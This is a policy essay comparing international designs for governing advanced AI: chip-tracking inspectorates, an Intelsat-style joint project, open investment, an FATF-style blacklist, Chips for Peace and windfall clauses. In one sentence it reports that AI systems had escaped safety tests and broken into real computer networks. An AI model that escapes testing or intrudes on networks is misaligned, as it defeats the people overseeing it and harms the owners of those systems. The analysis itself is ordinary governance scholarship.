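Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "superintelligence", with a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them at their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. He also said that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

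The U.S.-China dialogue has no budget and no published rules that bind either side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The dialogue's advantage over the UN and WAICO is that both governments have authority over the companies that build the most capable systems, so they could act on what they agree.

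It is about protection, and Bessent did not list sharing AI with poorer countries among its aims. His remarks concern accidents and misunderstandings. Other countries would still benefit if a warning helped stop a dangerous system before it spread. But if the two governments kept the warning to themselves, a hospital or power company elsewhere would be no better prepared for an attack.

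## Which of the older designs could work for AI?

No international body can yet inspect an AI developer, own part of a leading model or oblige a company to share its profits. People who want such a body usually model it on an existing one. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and Guterres soon backed the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported that the search for a single global body faded within a year because the problems and the parties involved were too varied.

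The idea returned in 2026, after AI systems had escaped from safety tests and broken into real computer networks. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI passed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

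### What an analogy can prove

Hatz, reviewing research that compares AI with nuclear technology, thinks the comparison can supply useful concepts and warnings. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz thinks many of them overlook these uses. "Mutual assured AI malfunction", for example, adapts the concept of Cold War deterrence. A country would hold back from seizing a decisive lead in AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a warning from the wartime atomic bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its heavy security. He concludes that developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.

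These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that an institution would work a second time. The conditions that made it work the first time would have to be present again, and four of them seem especially important.

| Condition | Nuclear safeguards | Intelsat | Financial blacklists | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce input that someone can track | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Satellites and rockets | Access to dollar payments | Advanced chips |
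| Few suppliers | A small group of exporters | At first, only the United States | The banks that clear dollars | Few for chips, but anyone can copy a published model |
| Behaviour that outsiders can check | Material at declared plants | Use of the satellites | A country's laws, and less easily their enforcement | Large data centres, and less easily what a model can do |
| A benefit worth complying for | Reactors and fuel | Cheap international calls | Foreign investment and trade | Chips, models and customers |

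AI meets the first condition well and the next two unevenly. Whether it meets the last depends on what the owners of chips and models are willing to offer.

### An IAEA for AI

Under most versions of this proposal, inspectors would inspect computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, explains that many properties of advanced models are difficult for even their developers to verify. Chips, however, are physical objects that inspectors can count.

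*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requiring developers to report any training run larger than all previous ones and submit it to independent tests. In 2025 it put that threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them would need about 96 days for a run of that size. They would draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company.

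Inspectors could start at the few factories that make such chips and record where each one goes. They would then visit data centres and check what the chips had been used for. In a design that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, each chip would regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could repeat small parts of the run and see whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer secretly used a tenth of its chips for something else, a random check of 30 chips would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those.

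Tracking AI chips is easier than nuclear inspection in one respect, because small errors matter less. At a large plutonium plant, a small measuring error can hide enough plutonium for several bombs. If inspectors lost track of 1% of 100,000 chips, whoever had the missing 1,000 would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

But the same chips can train a medical model or one that helps design weapons, and AI has no equivalent of uranium enriched to 90%, which is suspicious wherever it is found. The size of a training run is only a rough sign of danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that pace, a run that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over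 two years. An agency would have to either keep lowering its threshold, which would bring in more and more harmless projects, or test finished models as well.

The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear power stations in Japan, because the Japanese government agreed to inspections and its companies have to obey. This weakens a second objection, that private companies build AI whereas governments built the first bombs. AI developers would worry about their secrets, but Shavit's fingerprints are meant to let inspectors check a training run without taking away a copy of the model.

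Copying is much harder to deal with. Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads one that its developer has published, doesn't need a training run. Hatz notes that the nuclear field has no direct parallel to this. Developers can also copy part of a rival's work through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation attempts by several Chinese developers. Moonshot, one of the firms Anthropic named, had earlier denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation.

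Supporters can reply that a copied model still needs chips to run. A thief with a few machines could do some harm, but could not run a million copies at once. Recent US policy also suggests that chips remain a constraint. On 19 November 2026 the US government began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world if those centres give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu may slip from November to early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. These are forecasts from people close to the companies and from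 analysts, who also expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the gap by 2027. They suggest that an agency that relied on chip controls alone could delay AI development by only months, or perhaps a year or two.

The political difficulty may be greater than the technical one. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, or whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz summarises, is more hopeful about verification. He thinks its problems could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. That would remove one reason to refuse a freeze, but a government that expects to win the race would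 still have others.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider a more radical design, close to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, in which an international monopoly would develop the most advanced AI. As in that plan, any rival project would itself be a violation, so monitoring could be less invasive, but states would give up a good deal of sovereignty. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a verification regime or limiting the spread of AI is the most feasible.

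A narrower agency might be easier to create. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and to keep a register of serious incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). A register does not require counting the world's chips, and competing companies can still gain from knowing how a rival's system escaped, but it would do nothing about a developer that hid its accidents.

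### Shared ownership, by treaty or by share purchase

An inspectorate limits what developers do, whereas an international project would own what it built. In a Forethought study, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill suggest Intelsat as a model for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Member states would provide the capital, hire companies to do the work, and receive access, technical information and a return on their investment. The United States would hold most of the votes, but important decisions would also need some support from allies. MacAskill returned to the design in January 2026 and again gave the United States a majority.

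A leading country may agree to share even without serious pressure from abroad, as Forethought says the United States did with satellites in the 1960s. COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before the international agreement existed. The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they could not. The United States hoped to gain influence, and it needed other governments to allow ground stations on their soil.

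Hadshar and MacAskill think the United States depends on its allies even more for AI than it did for satellites. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. An international project could also attract allied researchers and make American leadership more acceptable abroad. Hadshar and MacAskill recommend Intelsat as one model to consider, but they don't claim that such a project would be a good idea overall.

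The comparison's main weakness is timing. Congress created COMSAT before anyone had built a commercial satellite network, so there was little to take over. AI companies already have customers, staff and shareholders. If governments bought the leading companies for, say, $3 trillion, the price would already include the profits investors expected. The members would gain financially only if AI turned out to be worth more than investors had expected. Governments could instead hire the companies as contractors, as Intelsat did. But the companies would have little reason to give up their most valuable product unless a law required it or the project could offer more computing power than they could get alone.

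Competition from China is another problem. Intersputnik, the Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat, started in 1971 and remained tiny. An American-led AI project that left China out would face a far stronger competitor from the start, and its leaders might feel less able to slow down for safety.

Sharing AI capacity is also harder than sharing a satellite signal. Each answer from a model uses chips and electricity, so a member that uses more may leave less for the others. If the project divided scarce capacity by investment, the poorest members would get the least. It could instead reserve a fixed share for them from the start, as WHO's influenza contracts do with vaccine. But the richer members would have to agree before they knew how scarce capacity would be.

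In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a looser form of shared ownership called open global investment. Private companies would keep developing AI under their host government's rules, but people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. This relies on existing company law and needs no new international organisation. A country that owned part of an American AI company would also have less reason to fear the company's success or to start a reckless project of its own.

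But shares spread profits only to those who can buy them. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion grows to $20 trillion. A Kenyan pension fund that had invested $1 billion would now own $20 billion, or about $350 for each Kenyan. If Norway's national fund had invested $50 billion, it would own $1 trillion, or nearly $180,000 for each Norwegian. Both would have made 20 times their money, but Norway's fund would own about 500 times as much per person. A donor could buy shares for the poorest countries, but would need to do so before the price rose.

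Foreign owners also depend on the host government, which can raise taxes on the company or block the sale of its products. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, its foreign investors lost access along with everyone else. Treaties that protect investors might get them compensation, but probably not access to the model. For a country that mainly wants money, Bostrom's plan is simpler than an Intelsat for AGI and could begin much sooner. A country that wants a say over what companies build, or guaranteed use of it, would get more from the Intelsat-style treaty.

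### A blacklist for AI

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes a standards body that would judge governments rather than inspect companies. He takes this approach from aviation, shipping and above all finance. A commentary in *Fortune* (2026) also argues that the financial comparison is better than the nuclear one, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, much as banks run the payment system.

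The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in the declaration of a G7 summit, and no government had to ratify a treaty. Officials from other countries review each member's laws against 40 recommendations and judge how well the laws work in practice. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF may put it on the "grey list", where it stays until it completes an agreed plan of reforms. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and in 2025 it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

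FATF cannot fine anyone and leaves the punishment to banks. Its members must tell their banks to take extra care with blacklisted countries. A bank that makes a mistake with a risky customer can be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to handle dollar payments, so many banks find it safer to avoid such countries altogether. Trager reports that grey-listed countries face higher costs and less investment, while blacklisted ones are largely cut off from world finance.

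The lists do seem to change laws. About 200 countries and territories have committed to FATF's standards, and the political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. Since a country must pass such laws to leave the list, this is fairly direct evidence that listing pressures countries to change their laws, but weaker evidence that less money is laundered. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that nearly all of those assessed were still poor or mediocre at getting banks and other firms to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing.

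Poorer countries bear much of the cost. In 2021 two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's national income. Some investors may have left because of the bad government that led to the listing, rather than the listing itself. But FATF evidently saw a problem, because in 2024 it changed its criteria so that the least developed countries would come under this kind of review less often.

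Trager's body would work in much the same way. Its members would agree on standards, such as a ban on models that pose serious biological risks, outside safety tests for companies, and strict supervision whenever AI systems develop their own successors. The body would certify countries whose laws met the standards and name those whose laws did not. Members could refuse to buy AI products that came through such a country, and refuse to sell it chips, cloud computing or their best models. The idea builds on Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who suggested that countries should have to apply such trade limits to be certified themselves.

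This design has two advantages over an inspectorate. First, laws are public, so the body can check whether American companies must report accidents without sending inspectors. Second, it could move quickly. FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body within months. He recognises that laws on paper are not enough, and would have the body collect data from leading developers and the companies that supply computing power.

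FATF has had most success with countries that depend on the financial system more than it depends on them, and less with the United States. Reviewers in 2016 failed the country on its rules for finding out who really owns a company, but FATF never put it on the grey list. Congress later passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the US Treasury said it would not enforce that law against American companies. In AI, the rules of the United States and China matter most, so a body that could discipline only countries like Kenya or Peru would have very little effect on safety.

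Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join if enough of their trading partners do. Those partners have some leverage, because the Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September call for a new body, but Japan did not. Using this leverage would be risky, because the United States could retaliate. The Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so the United States could block their export, and the Dutch could not easily replace them. Most of these countries also rely on the United States for their defence.

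Countries that buy AI may have more room to act than those that supply it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union should open their combined markets only to companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. An AI company would find it hard to give up all of those markets at once. If it did refuse the terms, though, hospitals and firms in those countries would have to wait for the technology.

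The United States might also build part of the system for its own reasons. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the organisation that supervises American brokers and is funded by them (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The body would supervise companies rather than countries. If it worked, Trager's body could certify it, and the United States would be joining a system that already accepted American rules. The other members would then have to decide whether those rules were strict enough, and would find it difficult to reject them.

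### Chips for Peace

FATF relies mainly on fear of exclusion. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, gives more weight to reward. In Hatz's summary, participating states would commit to regulating the development of advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs, above all chips, to states that stayed out. Trager also mentions rewards for countries that comply, but O'Keefe would oblige members to share the benefits.

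The reward could determine whether a country joins. Suppose that joining would cost a country $100 million a year, because it would have to pay for regulators and give up some projects, while staying out would cost it $60 million a year in lost access to chips. The country would stay out. If members also received computing power worth $50 million a year, the net cost of joining would fall to $50 million, and the country would join.

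If China offers to replace half of what the country would lose by staying out, the threat is worth only $30 million, joining is worth $80 million, and the country stays out again. The members would have to raise the reward above $70 million to change its mind. Conditional access therefore works best when the members control nearly all the supply. China is already courting developing countries through WAICO and its free models, so O'Keefe's participants would have to either include China or pay much more.

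A club of rich states that decides who may have a technology also looks much like the nuclear order that developing countries have complained about for decades. Hatz reports this criticism and describes one proposal to address it, an adapted Non-Proliferation Treaty that would limit the spread of advanced AI but include its own arrangements for sharing the benefits. The treaty would have to define the amount and timing of the help as clearly as the restrictions. Otherwise members could enforce the restrictions fully and share only what they chose to, as many have done with the IAEA's technical cooperation fund.

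So far the United States has adopted the restrictions without the sharing. Its November rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US government sees a high risk that they will end up in China. Legal 500 notes that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose some trading privileges. So the government that controls the most important chips is willing to attach conditions to them. A country that obeys can keep buying chips, but the rules offer it no subsidy or share of the profits.

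### Sharing chips, access or money

Governments could also share the benefits of AI without tying them to a safety regime. Dennis and colleagues describe three ways to do so. A country can receive resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and training. It can get access to finished systems through cheaper subscriptions or models that anyone may download. Or it can receive money, for instance from a fund financed by AI profits or taxes.

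They also discuss five objections, whose strength varies widely across the three routes. The first is that sharing may be unnecessary because markets will spread AI anyway. This is most plausible for access, since companies want customers and can add a new country at little cost. It is much less plausible for money, because markets don't distribute a company's profits to people who own no shares in it. The second objection, that the parties' interests conflict too much for sharing to happen, applies most strongly to money for the same reason.

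A third worry is that sharing spreads dangerous abilities, and a fourth is that it conflicts with the strategic aims of the leading states. Chips raise both worries because the recipient can use them for almost anything and may pass them on to a rival. A downloadable model is also hard to take back. An online service is safer because the supplier can block a user who asks for help with a weapon, but cash raises these worries least.

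The fifth objection is that the giver can use its help to pressure the receiver. The forms of help rank differently on this objection. A supplier can switch off an online service in minutes and stop a yearly payment at the next budget, but it can't easily remove chips already in another country's data centre. A government that cares most about independence may therefore want chips, the form of help that leading states are most reluctant to give.

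Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for health or education, while governments discuss the more ambitious options. This seems sensible because almost 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and a reliable internet connection would be useful to many of them even if AI matters less than expected. The Kenyan electricity trial is a reason to check whether people can afford to use a connection before funding connections on a large scale.

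### A promise made before the profits arrive

The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the best-known plan for sharing money. A company promises to give away part of its profits for the general good if they ever reach a scale no company has reached before. The clause measures profits as a share of world economic output, and the rate of giving rises in steps as that share grows, like an income tax.

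Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, and a company signs a clause in which it agrees to give nothing from the first $120 billion of its yearly profit (0.1% of world output), 5% of any profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and 30% of anything above that.

| Yearly profit | Given away at 5% | Given away at 30% | Total | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |
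| $500 billion | $19 billion | Nothing | $19 billion | 3.8% |
| $2 trillion | $54 billion | $240 billion | $294 billion | 14.7% |
| $5 trillion | $54 billion | $1,140 billion | $1,194 billion | 23.9% |

Giving a dollar a day to each of the 700 million poorest people would cost about $256 billion a year, which the payment from a profit of $2 trillion would cover. The payment from a profit of $500 billion would give each of them about $27 a year.

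The promise costs the company little when it signs. If shareholders think there is a 1% chance of a $2 trillion profit in some future year, the clause reduces the profit they can expect that year by about $3 billion. If the company signed only after making that profit, the same promise would cost it $294 billion. This is the main argument for acting early, while nobody knows which company will win.

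It is also why the company may later try to escape the clause. It could split into four firms that each earn $500 billion. If the clause treated them separately, together they would owe $76 billion instead of $294 billion. The company could also move profits to a partner that had not signed the clause, or spend them on data centres so that little profit appeared in the accounts. A well-written contract could count all related firms together, limit such deductions, and give an independent charity the right to sue. But it could not easily stop the owners from moving the business to a country whose courts would not enforce it.

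A windfall clause that a company's own board can rewrite would probably not last. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was the same kind of promise, and the company dropped it once it needed far more capital and the profits no longer seemed so remote. No outside beneficiary had a contract it could enforce.

A tax would bind every company in a country, including those that never agreed to share anything. But the US Congress has little reason to tax American firms for the benefit of people in Malawi. A voluntary clause is meant to provide that money without a tax. Even if a company honored the clause, it would pay out only after AI had made that company extraordinarily rich. It would not help a clinic get an AI model this year, and somebody would still have to decide who received the money.

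The designs act on different steps between an invention and the people it could help, so governments could adopt several at once.

| Design | Production | Spread | Division of gains | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | May slow large training runs | Only if members also get help | No direct effect | Checks chips and large training runs |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members pay for development together | Members get access | Returns follow investment | Members can vote for limits |
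| Bostrom's open investment | Brings in more capital | No direct effect | Profits go to anyone who could buy shares | Left to the host government |
| FATF-style body | Safety rules may slow releases | Cuts off countries on the list | Poorer listed countries may lose most | Presses governments to pass safety laws |
| Chips for Peace | Restricts chips for outsiders | Members share AI's benefits | Depends on the terms of sharing | Members must regulate developers |
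| Sharing chips or access | Chips let recipients build their own systems | Direct effect | Indirect, through cheaper services | Can make misuse easier |
| Windfall clause | Little effect when profits are ordinary | Late, if the money pays for access | Direct effect, but only on extreme profits | No direct effect |
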